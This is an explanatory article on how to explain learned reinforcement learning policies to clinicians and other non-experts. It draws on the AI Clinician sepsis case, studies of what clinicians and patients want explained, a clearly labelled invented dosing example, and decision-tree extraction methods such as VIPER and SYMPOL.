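# Explaining learned reinforcement learning policies to clinicians, decision-makers and other non-experts

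## What a learned policy is and why it is hard to explain

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns which action to take in each situation to do well over a whole sequence of decisions. It learns either by trial and error or from records of people's past decisions. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation the program may meet. Such policies play Go and control robots. Researchers have also trained them to suggest drug doses and ventilator settings, though Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, finds that most of the medical work is still far from routine use.

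The people who must act on a policy or approve it seldom built it. A doctor sees a recommended dose and has to decide whether to give it, while a hospital committee has to decide whether doctors should see the recommendation at all. Explaining a policy means helping these people understand what it does, and why, accurately enough to make those decisions well. This is harder than explaining a model that makes a single prediction, mostly because of how reinforcement learning works.

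### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

Consider a doctor who reviews an intensive care patient every four hours. The state is the information on which the choice rests, such as blood pressure, urine output and age. The action is the treatment for the next four hours. After each step comes a reward, a number that the system's designers attach to what happened: perhaps +100 if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies, and 0 at every step in between. The return is the total of the rewards from now to the end of the sequence. Designers usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

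return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward delayed by three days (eighteen four-hour steps) keeps 83% of its original value.

Most of the work falls to the Q-value, written Q(s, a). Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. "Expected" means an average, since the same dose helps one patient and fails another. Q-values obey a simple relation:

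Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy gives there. The worth of a dose now is the reward of this step plus the discounted worth of wherever the patient ends up. An algorithm can therefore work backwards from outcomes to earlier choices. Once it has good Q-values the policy follows at once: in each state, take the action with the highest one.

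When a doctor hears that a dose "has the highest Q-value", that is a claim about the patient's whole future, and it assumes that later doses will also follow the policy.

### Learning from records instead of trials

A program can lose a million games while learning Go. Nobody may experiment on patients like that, so healthcare systems usually rely on offline reinforcement learning, as Zhao notes. The algorithm learns from a fixed set of past records and never tries an action itself.

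Those records reflect the habits of the clinicians who made them. The sickest patients receive different treatment, often for reasons the doctor didn't record, so an algorithm can attribute the effects of severe illness to the treatment. The records may also list drugs that were ordered but never given. When clinicians rarely took an action, the few recorded cases can make it look better than it is, so a policy may recommend unusual treatments where the data support them least. An explanation that covers only the finished policy omits these problems with the data.

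### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Sepsis is a reaction to infection so severe that organs begin to fail. Doctors treat the fall in blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), but disagree about how much of each to give and when.

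The team started from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. For each patient, they took up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis, covering 48 variables such as vital signs, laboratory results and age, and divided it into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm then sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar measurements. Each group became one state, and the team added two end states, for discharge and death. For the actions, they divided fluid into five levels (none, and four bands of increasing dose) and did the same for vasopressors, which gives 25 combinations. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards.

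Next, the team counted how often patients in each state moved to each of the other states after each action. They used these frequencies as a model of how patients respond to treatment. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to restrict the system to actions clinicians had actually taken.

The last stage was policy iteration. The algorithm starts with a random policy and uses the transition frequencies to calculate the return that policy would bring from each state. It then switches each state to the action with the highest Q-value. Because these switches change the returns, it repeats both steps until no switch brings an improvement. The result is a list of 750 states, each with one recommended combination of doses. On average, the recommended doses included less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians had given.

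Researchers still dispute whether following it would save lives. Replying to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) described it as a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the clinicians in the data had taken the recommended action. They offered this as reassurance, and it is somewhat reassuring for those states. In the other 237, almost a third, at most 5% of clinicians had taken the recommended action, and a doctor who saw only the dose could not tell which kind of state the patient was in.

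Parts of this design are still in use. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) kept the four-hour steps and the 25 actions. But they dropped the 750 states and fed the patient's measurements directly into a neural network, so their policy can't be printed as a list.

### Why a policy is harder to explain than a prediction

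A model that predicts a tumour from a scan has one input and one output, and a biopsy later shows whether the prediction was right. A treatment policy lacks most of these features.

A learned policy's effects arrive late and depend on what people do in the meantime. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a traveller who walks out of the way to fetch a key that opens a shortcut later on. Fetching the key looks like a mistake to anyone who does not know about the shortcut. They also give a numerical example with two decisions in a row. Someone who habitually takes action A both times earns 1 + 1 = 2. The best policy takes action B both times and earns 0.5 + 2.5 = 3. A person who accepts the first recommendation and then goes back to old habits earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which is worse than ignoring the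 advice.

If the rewards change so that B earns 1.5 and A earns 1 at either step, the best policy is still B, then B, but following it at only one step now earns 2.5, which is better than the old habit. The two policies recommend the same action in every state, yet the warning "both or neither" is true only of the first. Nobody could find that warning by studying which action goes with which state, because it depends on the rewards and on what would have been best had the later action been unavailable.

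*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) proposes explaining an action by the outcome to expect at each later step, which is possible because a Q-value is a sum of expected rewards over time. This helps explain delayed effects, but the forecast still assumes that everybody follows the policy.

Each action also changes the states that come after it. If a policy starts vasopressors earlier, its patients will differ twelve hours later from those in the records, and Zhao points out that the model may be unreliable for these patients. The AI Clinician also does not consider how a patient reached their current state. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, warn that it could therefore recommend abrupt changes in vasopressor dose, against usual practice. A doctor would ask what has changed since the morning, but the system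 has no information about that except what the current measurements reflect.

A learned policy is also hard to explain because there may be no known right answer to compare its advice with. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), a study of how intensive care clinicians respond to the AI Clinician's advice, contrasts this with diagnosis. Developers can check a diagnostic tool against known or expert-agreed answers, but in sepsis the effect of treatment on any one patient is largely unknowable. Patients can die after the best possible care and recover after poor care, so a patient's outcome can't confirm the explanation for a dose. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* also reports that the AI Clinician often gave several actions similar values, without a strong preference for one. In such a state, the answer to "why this dose?" may be that another would do about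 as well.

The reward may not match what people want, and this is the easiest problem to overlook. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that a reward for survival alone lets the policy ignore low blood pressure. They built their own version of the system and showed a patient whose pressure stayed below the usual target for hours while the policy recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues fairly answered that a single patient in a different model proves nothing about theirs. They also said they had left blood pressure out of the reward on purpose, because trials had found no difference in deaths between different pressure targets, and treatment that improves the readings can worsen survival. On this view the omission is a merit, but a clinician who doesn't know about it will misread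 the recommendations by assuming they account for blood pressure.

A reward based on death alone also has gaps, because it treats all survivors as equal when, as Tan and colleagues observe, their complications and recovery can differ greatly. Tan and colleagues had a language model grade patients' discharge summaries from 1 to 5 and learned a reward from the grades. In the records, the resulting policies were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, while mortality was comparable to that of policies with outcome-based rewards. The choice of reward therefore changed the advice. Zhao treats this choice as partly moral, because the weights in a combined reward reflect judgements about severity and trade-offs. If small changes in the weights produce a very different policy, Zhao takes this as a sign of a problem with the reward specification, not as evidence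 that one policy is better.

### A made-up dosing policy

The AI Clinician is too large to calculate with by hand, so the example below is a much smaller policy. The policy and its numbers are invented and have no medical standing. It has four states and three actions: wait, give fluid, or give a vasopressor. A "dry" patient has too little fluid in the body, and a "fluid-overloaded" patient has so much that giving more does harm.

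| State | Share of decisions | Q: wait | Q: fluid | Q: vasopressor | Policy's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 70% | 90 | 86 | 84 | Wait |
| Low pressure and dry | 20% | 66 | 80 | 72 | Fluid |
| Low pressure and fluid-overloaded | 8% | 45 | 20 | 70 | Vasopressor |
| Normal pressure and fluid-overloaded | 2% | 85 | 60 | 78 | Wait |

The Q-values are points of expected return, not percentages of patients who survive. In each row the policy takes the highest.

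Each number in the table is an average over what could happen next, so different sets of outcomes can give the same number. For example, the value of giving fluid to a dry patient with low pressure is 80. Suppose that there is no discounting and no reward at this step. If fluid makes half of these patients stable (worth 90 from then on) and leaves the other half with low pressure and too much fluid (worth 70), the value is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80. The value would also be 80 if every patient moved to a state worth exactly 80. A doctor might well want to know which of these happens, but the table doesn't show it.

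The gaps within a row also show how much the choice of action matters. For stable patients, the most common state, waiting scores only 4 points higher than fluid, so the choice between them makes little difference by the policy's estimates. For the 8% of patients with low pressure and too much fluid, the vasopressor scores 25 points higher than waiting and 50 higher than fluid. The action depends on both measurements. Low pressure leads to fluid if the patient is not overloaded and to a vasopressor if they are, while overload without low pressure leads to waiting.

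The example includes overload because it is a realistic way for such a system to go wrong. Habli and colleagues note that electronic records cannot capture some fluid losses, so the AI Clinician might suggest more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much. A policy that could not distinguish the second row from the third would make this mistake.

### One decision or the whole policy, readable or explained afterwards

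Explaining a policy can mean explaining a single decision, such as why it recommends a vasopressor for this patient now. In the made-up example, an answer would refer to the third row, where fluid scores 20 and the vasopressor 70. Explaining a policy can also mean explaining it as a whole, that is, what it does across all four rows and how often each comes up. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith (2020) call explanations of one decision "local" and explanations of general behaviour "global". Saulières adds a target in between, a particular sequence of decisions, which for sepsis might be those made over one patient's three days.

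An explanation of how a policy behaves across all patients is easily mistaken for an explanation of its recommendation for one patient, which is what a doctor at the bedside needs. The 2018 AI Clinician paper came close to this mistake when its abstract described the treatment decisions as individualized and clinically interpretable. The support for this was a ranking of the variables that best predicted, over all patients, whether the policy would give each drug. Jeter and colleagues replied that such a ranking is at best a global measure and reveals nothing about an individual dose. The AI Clinician team's 2019 response defended the ranking as a way to compare the policy with clinicians, but agreed that it gives no interpretability for an individual patient.

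Some policies are readable in themselves because a short list of rules or a small table makes the decisions. Others need an explanation added afterwards, often by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. Puiutta and Veith call these intrinsic and post-hoc. People who read an intrinsic policy see exactly how it makes decisions, but a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the policy, so somebody has to check it. In 2020, Puiutta and Veith found that most methods imitated a complex model instead of building a simple one. Saulières, surveying work up to 2024, lists 54 papers that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate, although the main aim of some of the 54 was better performance.

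The made-up policy is readable in this sense. The AI Clinician's policy is also a table, with 750 rows, and anyone could print it. But each row is a cluster in 48 variables, and an entry such as "state 517: action 8" means nothing to a doctor, so Sivaraman and colleagues had to add an explanation when they built an interface for clinicians. For each of the 750 states, they trained a separate model to predict whether a patient belonged to it, then showed which measurements counted most. A doctor could learn from this how the system had classified a patient, but not why the recommended dose had the highest Q-value for patients of that sort.

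## Working out what each audience needs to know

The AI Clinician interface could show a doctor how the system had classified a patient, but whether that was worth showing depended on what the doctor was trying to decide. Developers often learn this late. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it prepared a model that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The team first tried technical methods for explaining the model, but these did not satisfy clinicians. A simple graph of the prediction worked better because clinicians could check it against their own assessment of the child. The graph may not suit a dosing policy, since the model predicts a risk and recommends no treatment, and only three clinicians tested it, on nine infants. But the team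 could have saved itself some work by first finding out what clinicians needed the explanation for.

### Ways of finding out

Sporsem and colleagues take four questions from earlier research: who needs the explanation, what it should explain, in what situation, and who or what should give it. For a policy, the explanation could cover a decision, a sequence of decisions, the whole policy or the reward.

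Interviews are the obvious way to find out what each audience needs to know. Sporsem and colleagues cite a comparison in which interviews were more efficient than focus groups or surveys, though it did not test observation. People also find it hard to judge an explanation they have never seen, so the Norwegian team showed clinicians working software. After each infant's screening, the team presented the prediction, collected comments and chose what to change before the next infant arrived. The hospital allowed the team to show a prediction only after clinicians had decided on treatment. That protected the infants, but it may have shaped the finding, since people who have already made up their minds will naturally compare a prediction with their own view.

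In process mapping, researchers start from the work instead of the software, writing down each step of care, who does it and where it goes wrong. Working from documents alone takes less effort. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026) tried this with 13 participants, who used written descriptions of how people use a system. Researchers can infer from documents where someone might want an explanation, but not how much time that person has to read it.

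### What each audience has to decide

Developers decide whether a policy is ready or needs more training, and they can spend days on that decision. They mostly want to know what the policy will do and when it will fail. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose that an explanation could also target a behaviour that recurs across many sequences of decisions. They define a behaviour measure as any function that assigns a number to a policy. For the made-up dosing policy, one such measure is the share of decisions about fluid-overloaded patients in which it gives a vasopressor, which is 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%. A developer who thinks that share is too high can then investigate why.

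Managers decide whether to introduce a policy, where, and under what rules. They usually have weeks to decide, and they learn little from a single recommendation. They need to know how the policy behaves overall, where it fails, whether staff can carry out its advice, and which legal requirements apply. Suppose a hospital wants to use the made-up policy on a ward that cannot give vasopressors. Staff could not follow the advice in 8% of decisions, and the next best action in those cases, waiting, scores 25 points lower. The other Q-values would be wrong too, because they assume that vasopressors will be available later if the patient needs them. Outside medicine, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) includes regulators and other stakeholders, as well as controllers, among the people who must understand such a system.

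People who work alongside an agent need to know what will happen next, because they decide, sometimes within seconds, whether to approve its next action, let it continue or step in. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that proposes actions to a power-grid operator, projects their likely effect on the grid and leaves the final choice to the operator.

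Non-experts may have more important questions than why a system acted as it did, although researchers often assume that this is mainly what they want to know. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. Only 9.8% were why-questions, while 21.4% were about details of what the robot had done. Participants also rated the importance of each of their questions from 1 to 5. Questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something, rated highest at 4.01, although they made up only 6.1% of the total. Why-questions rated second lowest at 3.58.

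The gap is modest, and the videos were mostly company demonstrations, which gave viewers little reason to ask why something had gone wrong. Still, a designer who counted questions without asking how important they were would have given potential problems a low priority. Questions also varied with experience. The 76 participants who knew little about robots asked more about simple facts, while the other 24 asked more about potential problems.

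Patients decide whether to accept a treatment, and sometimes whether they want AI involved at all. Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025), in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, ran online focus groups with 42 people in the United States, using four examples of AI tools in heart care. Participants asked who made the tool, how accurate it was, whether its developers had tested it on people like them, who oversaw it, and what it would cost them. Many wanted their own doctor to check the result and tell them about it, before or during use if the risk was high. Thirty-one of the 42 considered it important that the doctor explain how an AI result had led to a decision.

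The sample was unusually well educated (34 had at least a bachelor's degree), and the tools monitored or classified patients but did not choose treatments. Doctors may also be less keen to explain. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, a study of heart-tracing software, one clinician said that explaining things to patients usually made them more anxious. Some of Stroud and colleagues' participants had a similar worry about alerts for minor findings, but most participants still wanted to know when AI played an important part in their care.

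For a patient who chooses the dose, seeing what would happen if they changed a meal is more useful before eating than an account of how the software works. Spence, Uduku and colleagues (2020), in *A novel hand-held interface supporting the self-management of Type 1 diabetes*, used focus groups to design a device for people who inject their own insulin. The user can vary a planned meal and see how the predicted blood sugar and recommended dose change over the next two hours or so.

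Bedside clinicians decide what treatment to give now, often with several other patients waiting. *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, 2024) examines how the AI Clinician might fit into bedside care. The researchers interviewed a handful of doctors and nurses at three London hospitals, first to map sepsis care and then to discuss one patient. The mapping showed that choosing the amount of fluid and vasopressor was among the hardest parts of the job, that staff lacked clear treatment targets, and that only experienced nurses could adjust vasopressors.

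The patient was a 45-year-old woman, shown at four, seven and ten hours. At seven hours her average blood pressure was 99, well above the usual target of 65, and she was passing very little urine. The AI Clinician recommended almost twice as much fluid as she had actually received, and about a third of the vasopressor. Nurses worried about fluid overload, and one could not see why the system still recommended any vasopressor once her pressure had reached the target. It would have helped to tell that nurse that the AI Clinician's reward includes no blood pressure target; a list of influential measurements would not have answered the question. A junior doctor said they would follow the system at night only if it agreed with their own view and seemed sensible, and would prefer a colleague's second opinion. The study covered one case and very few people, so it can't show how common these reactions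 are, but it does supply specific questions for an explanation to answer.

### Eight kinds of information in intensive care

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined bedside needs in more detail. Two researchers joined six intensive care teams on their morning rounds at four hospitals in one system, and interviewed clinicians afterwards. A team typically saw five to ten patients in two hours, which leaves 12 to 24 minutes per patient, including everyone's reports and the discussion.

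The researchers then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while planning treatment for four real, complicated sepsis cases. All were fellows, doctors in specialist training who are starting to make treatment decisions on their own. Each physician had AI information for three cases and none for the fourth. The plans covered the next four hours and could include fluid, vasopressors or diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid).

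None of the seven interfaces in the study came from a policy learned by reinforcement learning. One model found the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, and every interface drew on those patients:

- Case Features described how the patient resembled or differed from them.
- Treatment Risk and Mortality Risk were ordinary predictions, of needing vasopressors after 12 hours and of dying in hospital.
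- Two interactive versions gave the same risks for whichever plan the doctor selected.
- Prior Clinician Actions showed how often doctors had chosen each treatment.
- Treatment Recommendation named a plan, so it looked like advice from a policy, but there was no reward or Q-value behind it.

The interactive risks resemble Q-values because they attach an outcome to an action. But they reflect whatever treatment came later, not a policy's future choices, and the risks for two plans may differ only because sicker patients received one of them. The study is therefore evidence about how doctors use certain kinds of information, but it did not test explanations of a learned policy.

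The interfaces combined eight kinds of information, which the researchers call reasoning cues:

| Information | Main influence on the physicians |
|---|---|
| Features typical of similar patients | None that the researchers observed |
| Features unusual among similar patients | Took a second look at conflicting signs |
| Risk score | If moderate, favoured a small trial treatment to learn more; if high or low, gained confidence in a plan |
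| Difference in risk between plans | Chose the plan with better outcomes; if there was no difference, felt free to follow usual practice |
| How often peers chose a plan | Gained confidence if it was common; reconsidered if it was rare |
| Whether over 60% of peers chose the same plan | Often followed a consensus; without one, accepted that several plans were reasonable |
| Mention of a plan | Considered a treatment they might have missed |
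| Recommended plan | Accepted it if it fitted their assessment; otherwise changed its timing, rejected it or looked for a reason behind it |

Merely mentioning a treatment had a surprisingly large effect. In one case, 19 physicians saw diuretics mentioned; 12 considered starting them, and nine did. Of the six who had no AI information, only one considered them. The effect occurred whatever information the interface gave about diuretics, so a display that lists a policy's alternatives only for information may still change what doctors do.

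Pointing out unusual features had a different effect. In another case, the interface flagged a history of heart valve disease, a reason for caution with fluid, although a recent scan showed no current disease. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked for further evidence and decided that the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI gave more than a litre. The warning unexpectedly made doctors more willing to give fluid because it led them to investigate and rule out the problem.

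Physicians found the information most useful for decisions left to their judgment, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw treatment. For decisions that follow a protocol, such as starting antibiotics early, they wanted confirmation at most. Several preferred to form their own impression first and see unusual features later, for instance if the patient failed to improve. Physicians disagreed about which outcome mattered. One thought mortality was the right measure, while another was thinking about how to get patients off vasopressors. In complex cases, they preferred figures from identifiable groups of similar patients to a recommendation alone. Unrealistic options frustrated them, as did interfaces that gave no answer because fewer than ten of the 100 similar patients had received the plan the physician had in mind.

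Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether any of this improved decisions. They also told participants that experts had validated the model and that its information was generally accurate, which may have made the physicians more receptive than they would be on a ward. More senior doctors might respond differently.

### A brief for one audience

These findings are enough to draft a brief for the made-up dosing policy. The patient has low blood pressure, the record suggests they are low on fluid, and the policy recommends giving more.

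| Item | Brief |
|---|---|
| User | An intensive care fellow preparing for the morning round |
| Decision | Whether to give fluid or a vasopressor for the next four hours |
| Question | "What if this patient already has too much fluid?" |
| Time available | Under a minute, within the 12 to 24 minutes for the patient |
| Error that matters most | Giving fluid to an overloaded patient whom the record makes look dry |
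| Explanation | The policy's assumption about fluid, what would change the advice, and what the record leaves out |

The Q-values show why this error matters most. Giving fluid to an overloaded patient with low pressure scores 20 when a vasopressor would score 70, a loss of 50 points. The opposite mistake, giving a vasopressor to a dry patient, loses only 8 points (72 instead of 80). If p is the probability that the patient is overloaded, the expected scores are:

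fluid = 80(1 − p) + 20p = 80 − 60p

vasopressor = 72(1 − p) + 70p = 72 − 2p

Fluid and the vasopressor are equal when p = 8/58, or about 14%. Above that, the vasopressor is better by the policy's own estimates, assuming that later treatment follows the policy and that the patient's true state is clear by then. In the made-up data, 8 of every 28 decisions about patients with low pressure (29%) concern overloaded patients. So the recommendation of fluid depends on having a fairly reliable record of the patient's fluid status.

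The explanation could therefore be three sentences: "The policy recommends fluid because the record suggests that the patient is dry. If you think the chance of fluid overload is above about one in seven, a vasopressor scores higher. The policy has no data from your examination of the patient." The fellow should read it after making a first assessment. Before building anything, the developers could try a paper version with a few doctors, including some cases in which the record is wrong about fluid, to see whether the doctors notice.

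## Turning a policy into rules people can read

The fellow's three sentences explain one recommendation for one kind of patient. A developer looking for mistakes, or a committee deciding whether to introduce a policy, needs to see the whole policy. One way to show it is to write it out as rules. The made-up dosing policy fits in a small decision tree that first tests whether blood pressure is low. If it isn't, the action is to wait. If it is, the tree tests for fluid overload to choose between fluid and a vasopressor.

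Each inner node of a decision tree tests one input, and the result determines which branch to follow. Every path ends in a leaf that names an action. This tree has two tests and three leaves, and it gives the same action as the policy in all four states. A neural network that takes in dozens of measurements has no such short equivalent, so developers have to search for a tree that does nearly as well.

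Researchers can make the algorithm learn a small decision tree or a short program directly, or they can train a neural network first and then fit a tree to it as a surrogate. Saulières counts 17 works that fit a surrogate tree and 10 that learn a tree directly. Trees are awkward to train directly because reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many tiny adjustments, and a tree doesn't change gradually. If the threshold in its first test moves slightly, either every patient's treatment stays the same or some patients go down a different branch and get a different drug.

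A surrogate decision tree can also replace the network instead of explaining it. The tree is then the policy, so it must perform well enough itself.

### Imitating a policy with a tree

The standard way to fit a surrogate tree goes round a loop:

1. Run the original policy through many complete sequences of decisions and record each state with the action the policy chose.
2. Fit a tree to these records, using an algorithm that picks, at each node, the test that best separates the actions.
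3. Run the tree in place of the original and record the states it reaches.
4. For each of those states, look up the action the original would have taken.
5. Add these answers to the records, fit a new tree, and go back to step 3. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in a final check.

After step 2, the tree has learned only from situations that the original policy gets into. Suppose it gives fluid a little too readily. Some of its patients become overloaded in ways that the original policy's patients never did. The records contain few examples of what to do next, so the tree is likely to make another mistake that takes the patient even further from the recorded situations. Steps 3 and 4 add examples of what the original policy would do in the situations that the tree's errors create.

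This loop, called DAGGER (for "dataset aggregation"), treats every mistake as equally bad. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) give a small example of how badly this can fail. An agent stands in the middle of a long corridor. The best policy walks left and turns down a side passage just before the end to reach a large reward. A copy that always walks left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the turning, but gets no reward. Another copy disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere because it always walks right, yet it finds a reward nearly as large at the other end.

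Their algorithm, VIPER, keeps the loop but gives each state a weight according to how much a wrong action there could cost:

weight(s) = highest Q-value in s − lowest Q-value in s

Before fitting each tree, VIPER redraws the examples in proportion to these weights. For the made-up policy, the redrawn examples would look like this:

| State | Share of decisions | Weight | Share of redrawn examples |
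|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 70% | 90 − 84 = 6 | 37% |
| Low pressure and dry | 20% | 80 − 66 = 14 | 24% |
| Low pressure and fluid-overloaded | 8% | 70 − 20 = 50 | 35% |
| Normal pressure and fluid-overloaded | 2% | 85 − 60 = 25 | 4% |

Patients with low pressure and too much fluid account for 8% of decisions but over a third of the tree's training data, because giving them fluid is the worst possible mistake. Each state's weight is based on the worst action there, even if the tree would make a less serious mistake. For example, giving a dry patient a vasopressor is 8 points worse than the best action, but the weight is 14 because waiting is 14 points worse. The weights also depend on the Q-values being accurate, so if these are too high for a rarely used treatment, the tree will learn that error too. Some networks produce a probability for each action and no Q-values. VIPER then uses the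 logarithms of the probabilities, which gives most weight to states where the network assigns one action a much higher probability than another.

On the video game Pong, the weighting made a large difference to size. VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, and the unweighted loop needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues reported these results for trees against the networks they imitated:

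| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Running robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. But trees with 769 or 9,757 nodes are too large for people to read. Bastani and colleagues wanted controllers that software could prove safe, not ones that people could read, and proving safety is far easier for a tree than for a network. For simplified Pong, they used a program to search for starting positions from which the tree would lose. It found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The researchers looked at that part of the tree, found a plainly bad action, added one test at the top to override it, and then proved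 that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, but they had no way of knowing whether it had others.

In medicine, the loop fails at step 3 because nobody can run a partly trained tree on patients to see which states it leads to. Developers could instead run it on a model of patients built from records, such as the AI Clinician's transition frequencies. The tree would then learn to recover from its mistakes only to the extent that the model correctly predicts how those mistakes affect patients.

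### Searching for the best small tree

A tree small enough to read may be too small to copy a complex policy, and trying to copy it can waste leaves on situations that never arise when the tree is in control. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, examined this with trees of at most seven tests and eight leaves. In one of their problems, an agent on a 12-by-12 grid of slippery ice has to reach a goal without falling into holes. VIPER's tree scored 0.19, on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best unrestricted policy scores 1. The original policy often passed through the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used leaves to copy its moves there. An agent following the small tree never got that far, and the tree had no spare leaves for avoiding the holes on the left.

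Vos and Verwer's own method ignores the original policy and looks for the small tree with the highest return. It describes the whole problem as a set of equations and hands them to a general-purpose solver. The main unknowns are which test goes at each node, which action goes at each leaf, and x(s, a), the discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The solver maximises

total return = sum over all s and a of x(s, a) · r(s, a)

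where r(s, a) is the average reward for that action in that state. Two conditions apply. The agent must leave each state as often as it starts there or arrives there (with later arrivals discounted), and x(s, a) must be zero unless the tree gives action a in state s. On the ice, the resulting tree scored 0.68. Across 13 problems, with two hours for each, the method equalled or beat VIPER on 11 and came close to the best unrestricted policy on eight. In one navigation problem, a tree that copied the best policy exactly needed 68 tests, and a tree with seven did just as well.

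These results weaken the common assumption that a readable policy must perform worse, at least for small problems. But the solver needs a complete list of states, with the probability and reward of every transition. The AI Clinician's model meets this requirement and, with 750 states, is similar in size to these problems, but any tree built on it would reproduce the faults in its transition frequencies. Running time also grows quickly with the size of the problem. In noughts and crosses, which has 2,424 states, the solver had scored only 0.43 when it reached its two-hour limit, while VIPER scored 0.80.

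In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) try to remove these limits by breaking the search into rounds. Each round calculates how much every state is worth under the current tree, then finds the tree that chooses best given those values. They tested this on nine problems with up to 7,958 states, again using trees with at most eight leaves. In one problem, a tiger chases an antelope around a small grid, and eight rules cover all 625 states. The researchers could describe these rules in words. For example, when the antelope is near the left wall, a tiger far off to the side first closes the sideways gap.

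The results depended heavily on where the search began. On the firewire problem, SPOT scored −0.01 without a starting tree and 0.64 when it started from a tree that Vos and Verwer's method had found in five minutes. On the tiger problem, starting from that method's tree lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.65. Each round of the search finds the best tree for that round, but Xiong and colleagues can guarantee the best result overall only if some tree of the permitted size matches the best unrestricted policy. Developers of a complicated treatment policy would rarely know in advance whether such a tree exists.

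*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree by trial and error, using the same algorithms that train neural networks. It needs no list of states. The tree chooses actions with ordinary yes-or-no tests. Because the sudden changes in these tests are a problem for training, SYMPOL treats them as gradual when it works out how to adjust them, but only then. The finished trees average about 50 nodes. Earlier methods trained "soft" trees, which blend several inputs and branches at every node, and then simplified them for display, which sometimes made them perform much worse. SYMPOL doesn't need that simplification, so people read the same tree that was trained.

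Marton and colleagues report that SYMPOL performed comparably to neural networks on most of their test problems. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a later account of SYMPOL, consistently ranks it among the best readable methods, but adds that trees work best with inputs that fall into categories. This is a limitation in intensive care, where most inputs are continuous measurements. SYMPOL also uses a neural network during training to estimate how good each situation is, so a doctor could read the resulting rules but not the estimates that led to them.

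### Policies written as short programs

Each test in an ordinary tree compares one input with a threshold. A program can also do arithmetic, such as subtracting the last blood pressure reading from the current one, which would let a rule respond to a sudden fall. In an early approach from 2018, Verma and colleagues defined a small programming language for policies, trained a neural network, and then searched for a program in that language that behaved like the network. The programs were readable, but Bastani and colleagues note that networks outperformed them even at balancing a pole on a cart. Programs are still studied less often than trees. Saulières lists eight works on programs and 27 on trees.

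Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, turned networks for ten control tasks into decision trees written as Python code, with up to 1,024 leaves each. The code roughly matched the network's score on most tasks and beat it on one version of a moon-landing game. It scored far lower on the two hardest tasks, with 5,023 against the network's 8,898 on the half-cheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 on a walking robot. An earlier half-cheetah tree by Bastani and colleagues kept 96% of its network's score, but it was nearly five times the size of Ringer and Tokic's tree and imitated a network that scored less than half as much as theirs.

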